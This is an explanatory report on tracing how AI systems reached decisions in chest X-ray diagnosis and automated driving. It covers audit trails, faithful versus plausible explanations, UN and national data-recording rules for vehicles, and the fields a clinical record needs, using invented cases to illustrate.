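# Tracing how an AI system reached a diagnosis or a driving action

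## What it means to trace an AI decision

Tracing an AI decision means working out, after the event, how an AI system produced a particular output, such as a diagnosis from a scan or a braking command in a car. It draws on accident investigation, software engineering, where engineers have long linked each part of a program to the requirement behind it, and explainable AI, which is research into showing people why a model produced a given result. Tracing is harder for AI than for older software because these systems learn from examples instead of following rules that engineers wrote for recognising pneumonia or a pedestrian. Training adjusts millions or billions of numerical settings until the outputs match the examples well enough, and nobody can simply read a rule off those settings.

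Two invented cases serve as running examples. In the first, a hospital uses a model that scores chest X-rays for pneumonia on a scale from 0 to 1. A patient arrives short of breath, and the model scores the image 0.87. The software flags the image because the score is above its threshold of 0.60, and the doctor prescribes antibiotics. Two days later, a CT scan shows heart failure and no pneumonia. In the second case, an automated car approaches a pedestrian crossing at 40 km/h and brakes hard although nobody is there, and a van hits it from behind.

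### Four questions about one decision

An auditor who has to say what happened in either case can use an audit trail, a time-stamped record of what the system received, what it put out and what people did with the output. For the X-ray, the trail holds the image file, the score, the flag and the time the doctor opened the result. For the car, it holds sensor data, speed and brake commands. Dedicated recorders store some of this data. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) calls for a trail that records human decisions, such as approvals and waivers, as well as technical events, and in which any later tampering shows.

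Tracing a decision also means identifying which software, inputs and people produced the output. Version records, configuration files and sign-offs provide this information. A product name is not enough. *Model Routing as a Trust Problem* (2026) points out that two requests under the same visible model name may have gone to different versions, received different amounts of computing effort, or fallen back to another model. In *From Traceability to Justifiability*, Azarang (2026) surveyed the documentation of 47 platforms that organisations use to release software and run AI models. By default, none of them records a combined fingerprint of the model version, instructions, tools and settings, which is a code computed from their content that changes if any of it changes. This suggests that organisations get such a record only if they ask for it, though the survey covers general-purpose platforms,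 and a careful maker of medical or driving software may well record more.

Tracing a decision also means finding out which part of the input made the difference. A patient's X-ray may show a pale patch in the lower lung, an enlarged heart, a tube and a letter marker, and the audit trail preserves all of them without ranking them. To learn which one moved the score, someone has to run a counterfactual test, in which the model is run again with one thing changed and the outputs are compared. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) distinguishes records that let an investigator put the steps of a decision in order from those that make it possible to re-run one step while keeping the rest unchanged. According to Mahale, most monitoring tools already record the order of the steps, but a claim about causes requires the rerun.

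Finally, an auditor may ask why people built or trained the system to respond that way. The evidence predates the incident, often by years. It includes training images and their labels, design targets, test results, and the meeting at which someone chose 0.60 as the threshold. In *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020) showed how training data can lead a model to rely on a shortcut. Their networks could identify a patient's age and sex from the image, and when the training set was skewed towards older patients, a model for heart failure used age as a shortcut. A log of a single diagnosis would not have revealed the skew. The model's AUROC, a measure on which 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is a perfect ranking of sick above healthy, was 0.66. A training method designed to prevent the shortcut raised it to 0.84.

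*Outlining Traceability* (2021) counts how and why a system was created as part of traceability. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, start the records even earlier, when an organisation commissions the system, because problems often begin with how people use the model or what they assumed, rather than in the model itself. They also warn that incomplete records can mislead an investigator about where the fault lies. There may also be no single fault. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, draw on decades of research into industrial disasters to argue that accidents arise from combinations of conditions, sometimes with every component working to specification. In the invented crash, the perception software might report a doubtful object and the planning software might brake for it, both as designed, while the van follows at a distance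 many drivers keep.

Answering one question can therefore leave another unanswered. According to *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026), many logs hold enough information to replay a decision but too little to judge whether the model was fit for its purpose. The hospital could reproduce the 0.87 exactly and still not know whether anyone had tested the model on patients with heart failure.

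A trace is an account of how a particular output came about, supported by records and tests. An explanation is a statement or picture offered as the reason for an output, such as a sentence on a car's display or a heatmap, a coloured overlay meant to show which parts of an image influenced the result. A trace can include an explanation, but only as a claim that somebody has to check.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

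*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) draws the distinction that matters most for checking, between plausible and faithful explanations. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. It can be one without being the other.

Suppose the heatmap for the invented X-ray highlights the pale patch in the lung, and the doctor finds that sensible. The explanation is then plausible. If the score also drops sharply when a technician blanks out the patch, but hardly moves when the technician blanks out anything else, the explanation is faithful as far as this test can show.

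Jacovi and Goldberg describe how an explanation can be plausible but unfaithful, using the example of a separate text generator that learns from explanations written by people. Its explanations sound right because they imitate human ones, but nothing guarantees a connection with the model that made the decision. Kamalov (2026), in *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, measured a related failure in a model that predicted which of 307 people with mild cognitive impairment would develop Alzheimer's disease within 36 months. Kamalov hid the results of expensive tests, such as brain scans for amyloid protein, let software fill the gaps with substitute values, and applied a standard method for dividing the credit for a prediction among its inputs. Between 12% and 23% of the credit went to tests whose results the model had never received, depending on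 how the software filled the gaps. With four tests missing, the share was 28% to 45%. The credit has an arithmetic basis, since the substitute values entered the calculation, but a clinician who reads that the amyloid scan raised the risk will take this as a finding about the patient.

An explanation can also be faithful but implausible, as a well-known example from chest radiology shows. Doctors treat a pneumothorax, air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, by inserting a drain, so many X-rays with this diagnosis also show a drain. *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018) warns that a model may learn to detect the drain and then miss patients who haven't been treated yet. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites an earlier test that found an AUROC of 0.940 on images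 with drains and 0.770 on images without. A gap this large suggests reliance on drains across the test set, but it doesn't establish what decided any single image. If a drain did decide one, "the drain raised the score" would be a faithful explanation but a terrible medical reason. It would also be the most useful explanation to have, because it exposes the defect.

Some explanations are neither convincing nor faithful to how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights words in a text to explain a model's output. When the model is right, the tool highlights random meaningful words, and when the model is wrong, it highlights random punctuation. The words look more convincing than the punctuation, but both are unrelated to how the model reached its output. People would still make better decisions with this tool, because the highlighted punctuation would alert them to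 errors. An improvement in users' performance is therefore not evidence that an explanation is faithful. People's opinions of how good an explanation looks aren't evidence either, because anyone who could judge its faithfulness by looking at it would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation.

An explanation can be faithful even when the answer it explains is wrong. Suppose a car's software labelled a shadow as a pedestrian and braked because of that label. The explanation "The car braked because its software registered a pedestrian" is faithful, even though the crossing was empty. Jacovi and Goldberg insist that a test of faithfulness should not compare explanations with the correct answer, because mistaken outputs need explaining as much as correct ones. Most of the work in investigating an incident is explaining mistaken outputs.

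They also doubt that a perfectly faithful explanation will ever be found. Any explanation short enough to read simplifies the calculation it describes and will fail on some inputs, so they propose asking how faithful a method is for a given task or group of similar inputs. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) separates the cause of an output from the reasoning that people infer from the explanation, and describes highlights that correctly identify the cause but still mislead readers about the reasoning.

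### How four kinds of system turn input into output

An X-ray image classifier receives a grid of brightness values. Layers of arithmetic turn the grid into patterns such as edges and textures, then combinations of these, and finally a score for each disease. Separate software compares each score with a threshold. A hospital can record the image as the model received it (after any resizing or cropping), the model version, the raw scores and the thresholds. It can also save the numbers passed between layers, but they have no labels linking them to medical findings such as an enlarged heart.

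A language model takes text as input, which software cuts into small units called tokens. The model calculates a probability for every possible next token, the software picks one, often with some randomness, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete. An operator can save the prompt, any documents the system looked up, the settings and the full output. The output may include a chain of thought, the reasoning text that some models write before an answer. The model generates this text too, and whether it accurately describes how the model reached its answer is still an open question.

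Rerunning a language model requires more than this. Mahale's list includes the source of each random choice, the probabilities at the time, and details of the hardware and serving software, because a model can give different answers even with a fixed random seed and the randomness setting at zero. In a constructed four-step decision, a step with no connection to the outcome appeared to have exactly the same effect as the decisive step when the later steps of each rerun drew fresh random numbers. Reusing the original random numbers distinguished the two in most runs, but in about one run in ten the decisive step, like the unconnected one, showed an effect of zero. Mahale used artificial examples and has not tried the list on a live system.

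**Modular driving systems** split the task of driving among several modules. Perception software turns camera, radar or laser data into a list of objects with positions and speeds. Prediction software estimates where each object will go. Planning software chooses a path and a speed, which a controller converts into steering and braking. Engineers can record what passes between the modules, so an investigator can check whether a phantom pedestrian first appeared in the object list or only in a predicted path. But one engineer in *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023), an interview study with 19 participants, said that the module at fault is not easy to find, and that a module may work properly yet behave strangely in combination with something else.

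Good links between the stages make a decision easier to trace. *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (2026) describes a logging framework that preserved a complete chain from decision back to sensor data in 98.6% of 500 robot decision cycles, and in 99.0% of those in a pedestrian-crossing scenario. These percentages measure whether the links exist, but a complete link from a brake command to a camera frame does not prove that anything in the frame caused the braking.

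An **end-to-end driving model** is a single network that takes in camera images and outputs a path or control commands. The developer trains it as a whole, typically on recordings of human driving, and it need not produce a list of objects. The vehicle can still record the images, its motion, the model version and the planned path, but there are no readable intermediate results unless the developer has trained the network to produce extra outputs such as detected objects. A vision-language-action model also writes text about the scene alongside the path. An investigator can read this text, but as with a chain of thought, it is an open question whether the text reflects how the model chose its output.

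### Who asks for a trace

A clinician needs to be able to weigh a model's reasons against their own judgement. Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2026), in *Critical Engagement*, describe a doctor who prefers one treatment while a model recommends another. The doctor finds that the model relied partly on the patient's ethnicity, investigates, discovers a genetic risk that the first assessment had missed, and changes the plan. In another case, the doctor might find that the model had made a spurious connection, and overrule it. Both outcomes depend on the explanation being faithful, and Lim and colleagues restrict their argument to explanations that closely match how the model actually works.

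Cobbe and colleagues argue that people care more about the purpose and outcome of the whole process than about how a model works internally, and that it is unfair to make them responsible for understanding the model. A patient diagnosed with heart failure would usually want to know whether software played a part in the diagnosis, whether the doctor checked it, and how to complain. Some laws now give people a right to some of this information.

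Crash investigators need a timeline first. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, set out a draft standard from the engineering association IEEE, since ratified according to *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023), that grades what a robot offers them on five levels:

| Level | What the investigator gets |
|---|---|
| 1 | A recording of the surroundings before and during the accident |
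| 2 | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and outputs to motors and brakes |
| 3 | The same log in a standard format, with high-level decisions added |
| 4 | The reasons for those decisions as well |
| 5 | Tools for visualising the log |

A reason logged at level 4 is still an explanation in the sense above, and recording it does not make it faithful.

Regulators look beyond the single case and ask whether the manufacturer tested the system properly and whether the same failure could recur elsewhere. *Accountability Framework for Healthcare AI Systems* (Bagave, Westberg and colleagues, 2025) notes that in healthcare, different authorities govern the data, the model and the treatment, and none oversees the whole chain. A court has to decide who is responsible for the harm, and it depends heavily on evidence from others. Winfield and colleagues expect lawyers and expert witnesses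 to use the investigators' findings along with the company's quality-control and risk-assessment records.

The developer wants to know what to change. To find this out, the engineers in the automotive interview study wanted links from a failure back to the model, the dataset, the safety goal and the specific traffic scenario the goal was meant to cover.

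## Recording what an automated vehicle did

A crash investigator may find up to three records of an automated journey. An event data recorder (EDR) stores a few seconds of data on the vehicle's motion, seat belts and airbags around a crash. A data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) logs what happened around specified events and when the vehicle was under the control of its automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task. The manufacturer may also keep its own sensor and software logs. In the invented crash, where a car brakes for an empty crossing and a van hits it from behind, some of these records would be much more useful than others.

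### Three records of one journey

EDRs grew out of research into crashes and restraints. UN Regulation 160, which covers EDRs in cars and vans, requires readings of speed, braking and accelerator use twice a second for the five seconds before a crash, and much more frequent readings during the impact. Chen and Hynd (2025), in *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, a study for the UK's Department for Transport, point out that an EDR typically records only when a crash is severe enough to deploy the airbags. An EDR may therefore keep no record of a car knocking down a cyclist, and the van's push from behind might not trigger the recorder either. If it did, the data would show the car slowing sharply, but a conventional EDR does not log whether an ADS or a person was driving.

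The Data Storage System for Automated Driving (DSSAD), which Chen and Hynd compare to an aircraft's black box, logs a time-stamped flag when the automated driving system (ADS) takes or gives up control, asks the person on board to take over, starts an emergency manoeuvre, or detects a collision or a severe fault. Certain events also trigger a more detailed recording. According to Chen and Hynd, if the control flag shows that the ADS was driving at the time of a crash in Great Britain, the company authorised to answer for the system is liable, and the person in the driving seat is not.

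A manufacturer's own logs can contain much more. In a modular system, they may include raw camera and radar data, the list of detected objects, predicted movements, the planned path and software error messages. But the company largely decides what to keep, how often to sample it and when to delete it. Outsiders may also need the company's software to read the files.

| | EDR | DSSAD | Manufacturer's own logs |
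|---|---|---|---|
| Contents | Speed, braking, accelerator, seat belts, airbags | Changes of control, faults, fallbacks, collisions; motion, sensor data and images around a trigger | The company's choice, up to raw sensor data and planned paths |
| Rate | Twice a second before the crash, under the UN rule now in force | One time stamp per event; a set interval for each kind of detailed data | Up to the full speed of the sensors and software |
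| Period | About 5 seconds before impact | Events over months; images for 14 seconds around a trigger | The company's choice |
| Trigger | Airbag deployment or a sharp change of speed | Listed events; a collision or similar for detailed data | Continuous, or the company's own triggers |
| Readers | People with a reading tool and a legal right to the data | People with a legal right, through an interface that follows a public standard | The company, and anyone it or a court admits |

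### The UN rules of June 2026

UN Regulation 157 introduced the Data Storage System for Automated Driving (DSSAD) in 2020 for systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. It requires a log of events but not images, and a note in the regulation suggests enough storage for 2,500 time stamps, or about six months of use.

In June 2026, committees of the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, known as WP.29, adopted a UN regulation covering automated driving systems in general and established a parallel global technical regulation (GTR), according to *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026) from GlobalAutoRegs, a website that summarises papers on vehicle rules. There are two texts because they fall under separate treaties. Countries in the 1958 agreement recognise each other's vehicle approvals, while those in the 1998 agreement, including the United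 States, use the GTR as a starting point for national rules.

UN Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026) sets a longer wait than the expected one of roughly one month reported in UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*. Under the treaty, the regulation is considered adopted unless more than one-fifth of the member countries object within six months of 30 July 2026, so it can take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest.

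Both texts require a DSSAD to store two kinds of data. The first is time-stamped events. GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document* lists events such as switching an automated driving feature on or off, leaving the operational design domain (the roads, weather and speeds the manufacturer designed the system for), and fallback, which is the system's response when it can't continue normally. Fallback may end in a mitigated risk condition, for example with the car stopped on the shoulder. The second is time-series data, which covers the vehicle's motion and information from its sensors around a triggering event such as a collision.

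The event log can establish a sequence of events even without a collision. Suppose fog rolls in and the ADS records that it has left its permitted conditions. It issues a takeover request, the driver doesn't respond, and it stops the car on the shoulder. Four time stamps would show how long the driver had to respond, but not whether the fog was really there or whether the system should have detected it sooner.

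Camera images are mandatory in the time series. The drafts had left the condition for recording "visual images" blank in the data table. In April 2026 the drafters corrected both texts to read "Mandatory", with an interval from 7 seconds before the triggering event to 7 seconds after it, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The UN working party on automated vehicles adopted the amendments in May, and they went into the final version in June (GlobalAutoRegs, *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, 2026). For the invented crash, at 40 km/h, the images would cover the last 78 metres or so and should show that nobody was on the crossing.

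The duty to record data doesn't by itself give anyone access to it. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises guidance discussed in July 2026. Under this guidance, DSSAD data may be stored in the vehicle or elsewhere, but must be readily available through an electronic interface that follows a public standard. The car's display must also show when the feature was switched on and off, although data protection rules may restrict access to the time stamps. An owner could then learn that the ADS had been active but not exactly when, which would be of little use in a dispute over a crash. The UN working party hopes the guidance will be adopted in March 2027.

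Some recording rules remain unsettled. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UK listed open questions in September 2026 about what a vehicle should record after it reaches a mitigated risk condition, and offered three options for recording after it leaves its permitted conditions. Recording after a stop matters because a car that stops safely in a live lane may be hit a minute later.

### What two or ten readings a second can settle

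At 50 km/h a car travels 13.9 metres per second. A recorder that takes 10 readings per second captures one every 1.4 metres. At 2 readings per second, the gap is 6.9 metres, which is longer than most cars.

The difference matters more once the driver or the ADS brakes. At a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, typical of hard braking on a dry road, the car stops in about 2 seconds and 14 metres. Two readings a second give about four points for the stop, and the speed falls by nearly 13 km/h between points. If the car hits something just before a reading is due, the last stored speed may be too high by almost that much. Ten readings a second give about twenty points, and the possible error falls to about 2.5 km/h.

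| Question, for a car at 50 km/h | 2 readings a second | 10 readings a second |
|---|---|---|
| Was the car speeding before it braked? | Yes, if its speed was steady | Yes |
| Where did braking start? | To within 6.9 m | To within 1.4 m |
| Did braking start within a second of a warning? | A recorded gap of 1.0 s could be anything from 0.5 to 1.5 s | The same gap means 0.9 to 1.1 s |
| Did the brakes release for 0.3 s? | The recorder may miss it | It catches about three readings |
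| Did the software list a pedestrian for a single camera frame, at 20 frames a second? | The recorder will probably miss it | It has about an even chance of missing it |

The slower rate is enough to determine whether a car was speeding, but not who reacted first. Even ten readings a second can miss a false detection that lasts for one frame. To catch it, the recorder would have to store every update of the object list or log each new object as a time-stamped event.

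Governments and industry have argued over this choice for the EDR. In March 2026 the UN group on recorders chose 10 readings a second over 2 for the next version of the EDR rule. According to GlobalAutoRegs, regulators wanted the higher rate for reconstructing accidents, while industry objected to the burden of implementing it. GlobalAutoRegs' *Subgroup on EDR* (2026) shows that the two sides still disagreed about sampling rates in June. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, a proposal in August would change the rates for various data, make emergency braking by the car a trigger for recording, and phase out approvals under the older rule between September 2031 and September 2033. If it passes, a car that brakes hard on its own could leave an EDR record even without an impact, but investigators will still be working with the older recorders for many years.

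Taking readings more often doesn't help if the recording starts too late. In May 2026 the UK's transport department gave the UN group an example from an investigation by the US National Transportation Safety Board. GlobalAutoRegs describes a first alert to the driver lasting 5 seconds, a second lasting 8 seconds, and a third telling the driver to put their hands on the wheel. The third alert therefore came 13 seconds after the first began. A recording that starts 5 or 7 seconds before the collision would miss the start of that sequence. A time-stamped log of the alerts would preserve the whole sequence in a few lines.

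The recorder also has to survive the crash. In February 2026 the same UN group agreed on wording about power and communication failures, but could not agree on fire-resistant storage. It has put the survival of EDR data on its agenda for a later revision, with a proposal planned for April 2027.

### Near misses, storage and privacy

If the van in the invented crash had stopped in time, no collision would have triggered the detailed recording, even if the car had braked at the same empty crossing every day for a month. Recording near misses would let investigators study such faults before someone gets hurt.

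In November 2025 the European Commission proposed that the DSSAD save its detailed data whenever the time to collision falls below a set limit, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project*. Time to collision is the gap between two road users divided by the speed at which it is closing. A car moving at 13.9 metres per second towards a stationary object 20 metres away has a time to collision of 1.4 seconds. The drafters left the issue for a second phase of work, and in March 2026 they were still asking for clearer definitions of a near miss and of the safety benefit of recording one.

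How useful the trigger is depends on how well it separates danger from normal driving. In October 2026 the Commission presented research on possible safety indicators, based on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP2, a large US study that recorded ordinary people driving. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving better (AUROC 0.883) than time to collision did (0.832).

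A score of 0.832 is useful for comparing fleets but rather weak for triggering a recorder. If the values for crashes and for normal driving both follow bell curves of equal width, a limit that catches 80% of crashes will also catch about 30% of the normal samples. Since nearly all driving is normal, most of the recordings would show nothing of interest. A stricter limit would save fewer of these uneventful recordings but miss more crashes. However, the Commission did not test these measures as recorder triggers, and a trigger could combine several of them.

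If the car calculates time to collision from its own list of detected objects, a trigger based on that value would also miss any pedestrian the software failed to detect, because there would be no value for that person. The DSSAD would save evidence of a phantom pedestrian, which would produce a very short time to collision, but missing a real one is usually the more dangerous fault. Adding hard braking as a trigger would not solve this, because the car would not brake for someone it had not detected.

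The main industry bodies, OICA for vehicle manufacturers and CLEPA for suppliers, submitted their own changes to the DSSAD text at the same time as the Commission's proposal. They have objected most clearly to sensitive triggers for lorries and buses. In *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026), they call sudden deceleration, the activation of safety systems and the vehicle's last stop unreliable signs of a crash. They argue that sudden deceleration is too sensitive a trigger when the recorder has to keep time-series data for several months. They would accept only a detected collision, together with either an optional trigger from the airbag system or a new independent one.

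Storage costs partly support this argument. If a car has eight cameras and compresses each one's video to 5 megabits per second, fourteen seconds of video from all eight take up 70 megabytes. One trigger a month would fill less than half a gigabyte in six months, but ten a day would fill about 126 gigabytes. That much memory is inexpensive relative to a new car, but it has to be secure, work in heat and cold, and last for years. A manufacturer could also delete the oldest near misses first and protect collisions, which would weaken the objection considerably. This policy would not help much if false alarms filled the recorder before anyone had looked at the real events.

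Video also creates a privacy problem that the older recorders largely avoid. The EU's General Safety Regulation of 2019 forbids an EDR to store anything that could identify the individual vehicle or its owner, including the last four digits of the vehicle's identification number. Street images may show faces, number plates and the front of someone's home, and most of the people in them have not agreed to be recorded. Because each extra trigger adds more of these images, a near-miss rule needs both a good trigger and limits on who can see the images and for how long.

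A new UN working group is due to take over the DSSAD and plans to meet for the first time on 7 December 2026. It has until January 2029 to deliver draft changes to the regulations.

### Objects detected and paths rejected

The mandated data include part of the system's internal state. In February 2026 the European Commission, Germany, the Netherlands and the UK proposed wording on "detected objects" for the DSSAD, and the drafters approved definitions later that month. A list of detected objects lets an investigator compare what the software detected with the camera images. If the images show an empty crossing and the list contains a pedestrian, the fault probably began in perception. If the list is empty too, the investigator has to look for another cause, such as an error in the map or a fault in the brakes.

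Planning software in many cars compares many possible paths and scores each for safety, comfort and compliance with traffic rules. GlobalAutoRegs' summaries of the drafts mention vehicle motion, sensor information, images and detected objects, but not the paths that the software rejected. Chen and Hynd do not list them either. They expect the time series to answer two questions about behaviour, "what happened?" and "how did the ADS respond?"

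The DSSAD doesn't record the rejected paths or their scores, so nobody can tell from it whether the car in the invented crash had a gentler option. The software may have evaluated slowing gradually and rejected it because it calculated that the phantom pedestrian was too close. It may have ignored the van behind, or detected the van and given it too little weight. The car's motion would look the same in each case, but the developer would have to fix a different part of the software. Telling these cases apart would require the manufacturer's logs or a rerun of the software on the recorded sensor data.

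The gap between what is recorded and why the vehicle acted is wider for end-to-end driving models, which may have no object list and may never compare separate paths. Even if a developer trains such a model to produce a list, the list may have little effect on the path the model chooses. A pedestrian on the list would then be a plausible explanation for the braking but might not be the actual reason, even if the list was stored in a tamper-proof recorder.

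Japan raised the problem at the UN in October 2026, saying that it is hard to see how end-to-end systems make decisions, to reproduce their behaviour and to find root causes after an accident. In a later update, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, Japan reported that governments and industry broadly agreed that Regulation 185 already applies to these systems and that the systems should not be a special case. Both groups also recognised that finding root causes is important. Japan now wants to discuss whether to amend the regulation or only the guidance. Guidance might be enough if it specified which intermediate results developers must store, but it would be easier to ignore.

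### National and regional rules

The EU had its own rules before the UN vote. The General Safety Regulation requires event data recorders for automated vehicles, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the technical conditions for approving the ADS of a fully automated vehicle. The most recent amendment, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), made it possible to approve cars with automated valet parking for unlimited production. Previously, approvals were given under a small-series scheme that limited each vehicle type to 1,500 registrations a year. The amendment also added parking tests and brought several definitions closer to the UN's, but it did not change the general technical requirements, including those for recording data.

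China has a mandatory national standard for the DSSAD, GB 44497-2024, which took effect on 1 January 2026, at least a year before Regulation 185. It is also preparing wider rules for automated driving. In January 2026 China's representative told the UN working party that these rules build on the draft GTR and add more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A manufacturer that sells in both China and Europe may therefore need to meet two sets of recording requirements.

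The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates Great Britain's system of authorisation, licensing and oversight, but much of the detail is still missing. Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation a step change for global AV use*, expects the UN rules to inform the technical requirements for approval, while secondary legislation under the Act covers authorisation, operator licences and monitoring in use. Chen and Hynd wrote their list of DSSAD data partly for this purpose. They asked collision investigators to separate essential data from data that would be nice to have, then drafted a specification for the priority items. Until the secondary legislation is in place, the Act's effect on what a British car must record remains uncertain.

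US federal law does not require vehicles to have a DSSAD. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the country's road safety agency, invited comments on the draft GTR in January 2026. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country in the 1998 agreement should start a process to adopt some or all of an established GTR into its own rules, and must give its reasons in writing if it decides that it cannot. A vote for the GTR in Geneva therefore does not change what American cars must record.

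NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving, with a comment period that runs until 31 July 2027. One possible chapter covers the monitoring, capture, reporting and governance of data. NHTSA has also asked for approval to reinstate a reduced version of its crash reporting requirements for three years. The requirements cover automated driving systems and driver assistance systems that need human supervision. The agency learns of a crash and its main circumstances from these reports, but they are not recordings of the drive.

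In December 2024, NHTSA issued a rule to lengthen the EDR record before a crash from 5 seconds to 20, and to increase the readings from 2 a second to 10. A 20-second record would have covered all three alerts in the UK's example if the third came no more than about 7 seconds before the crash. The rule applies to vehicles whose manufacturers choose to fit an EDR, as nearly all do.

California's Vehicle Code requires automated vehicles to have a separate device that saves the automated system's sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision. The data must be stored in a form that nobody can alter and remain available for three years. This covers much more of the approach to a collision than the UN's 7 seconds of images, but it too is saved only if there is a collision.

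## Recording how an AI-assisted diagnosis was made

The evidence about one AI-assisted diagnosis is spread across several systems, often from different companies. The image archive (PACS) stores and displays the scan, the radiology information system (RIS) holds the request and the report, and a separate AI platform runs the model. Hospitals have no equivalent of the DSSAD, which is a single recorder with a fixed list of contents, so an investigator who wants to know why a radiologist missed a tumour has to match these records by patient, image and time.

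### The fields of a clinical record

The record should contain the input exactly as the model received it, after any cropping, resizing or change of contrast. Otherwise nobody can tell whether the model overlooked a tumour at the edge of the lung or the software had cropped it out. Small differences in the input can also greatly affect a model's performance. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* (Li and Wang, 2026) describes a model whose AUROC on the same 100 microscope slides was 0.978 with images from a slide scanner and 0.895 with smartphone photographs. In live ultrasound, the operator chooses which images the model gets, so the record has to include that choice too.

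AI platforms hold images temporarily and then delete them, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *Integrating image analysis artificial intelligence with radiology reporting workflows (RIS and PACS)*, a 2026 consultation draft. The archive keeps the original scan but not necessarily the processed version. A hash, or digital fingerprint, of the processed file takes little space to store. A technician can later process the original scan again and check that the new file's hash matches the stored one.

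The record needs the model's version, because without it a rerun may test a different model from the one that analyzed the scan. The Royal College of Radiologists lists a change of version among the causes of altered performance, along with software failure and drift. The record also needs the versions of the preprocessing and display software, because an update to either can change a result even when the model stays the same.

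If a system stores only whether it raised a flag, an unflagged case could have scored 0.49 against a threshold of 0.50, or it could have scored 0.02. A slightly lower threshold would have caught the first case, while the second score suggests that the model detected nothing. Telling them apart requires the raw score and the threshold in force at the time.

The doctor may not have seen a result that is in the archive, for example because they had switched the overlay off or signed the report before the result arrived. Without a record of what the screen showed and when, nobody can tell whether the doctor dismissed a warning or never got it. Integrating the Healthcare Enterprise (IHE) publishes "profiles", which are instructions for using health data standards together. Its profile *AI Results (AIR)* (2022) left open whether to track everything a radiologist viewed or only what they explicitly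 acted on.

The doctor's judgement before seeing the AI result is probably the hardest field to obtain. The Royal College of Radiologists wants the AI analysis to be ready before anyone starts reading the scan, but it also wants trainees to form their own interpretation before they see the output. The same order could be used to record a doctor's judgement. The doctor would enter a provisional reading, and the software would time-stamp and lock it before showing the AI result. At 10 seconds a scan, a doctor who reads 100 scans a day would spend about 17 minutes on this. That is a lot for a busy department, but a hospital could do it for a sample of scans. Without the provisional reading, an investigator who finds that the doctor's diagnosis matched the model's can't tell whether the doctor reached it independently or followed the model, which would be automation bias.

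When a doctor overrides the model, the record should give the reason. Another doctor can check "old scar, unchanged since 2019" against the 2019 scan, but a rejection with no reason leaves little to check. The stated reason may sound plausible and still not be what actually led to the decision, especially if the doctor wrote it after learning that the decision was wrong. A time stamp at least shows when the doctor wrote it.

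### An invented case: a score of 0.42

Suppose a hospital uses a model that scores chest X-rays for lung nodules. Until 1 March, the software flags any score of 0.35 or more. An update that night raises the threshold to 0.50 because radiologists have complained about false alarms. One patient's X-ray scores 0.42, and the radiologist reports clear lungs. Eight months later, a CT scan shows a tumour, which is also visible on a second look at the X-ray.

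The supplier might blame the radiologist, and the radiologist might blame the software. The record could settle the matter in several ways:

| What the record contains | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Reading on 20 February, threshold 0.35, flag on screen at 10:14, rejection by the radiologist at 10:15 | The clinician dismissed a correct warning |
| Reading on 20 February, threshold 0.35, no flag in the display log | The result did not get from the platform to the screen |
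| Reading on 10 March, threshold 0.50, no flag; the old and new models both score the stored image 0.42 | The configuration change removed the warning |
| Reading on 10 March, threshold 0.50, no flag; the old model scores the stored image 0.71 and the new one 0.42 | The new model made an error that the old one did not, and the higher threshold let it through |

In the last row, either the old model or the old threshold would have produced a flag. An investigator who stopped after finding the threshold change would miss that the model change also contributed.

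It is harder to say whether 0.42 was itself an error. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) discusses a device that gives a patient an 80% chance of a disease that the patient turns out not to have. One such case can't establish a malfunction, since an 80% chance of disease leaves a 20% chance of no disease. For the invented X-ray, the hospital would need the model's scores on many confirmed nodules. If similar nodules usually score above 0.80, something about this image probably lowered the score. If many of them score between 0.35 and 0.50, the model is performing as it did in testing, and 0.50 was a poor choice of threshold.

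Stored scores also help other patients. Suppose the hospital has taken 10,000 chest X-rays since the update, and 300 of them scored at least 0.35 but less than 0.50. Radiologists can read those 300 again. If they find six tumours, the new threshold has prevented 294 false alarms but missed six tumours. A hospital that stored only flags could not make this comparison or find the six patients.

Even a complete record would not prove that a flag would have saved this patient, because the radiologist might have rejected it. If the radiologist had rejected nine out of ten flags in this range before the update, the higher threshold may have made little difference.

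### Formats that can carry the record

Most medical images use DICOM, a standard format that stores a picture with coded data about the patient, scanner and examination. The simplest way to return an AI result in DICOM is a secondary capture, a new picture with the model's marks drawn into it. Almost any viewer can display one, but other software cannot easily read a score from it, and users cannot hide the marks. A DICOM structured report holds findings and measurements as separate coded entries. It can also record the algorithm, its version and its parameters, so a supplier could include the threshold there.

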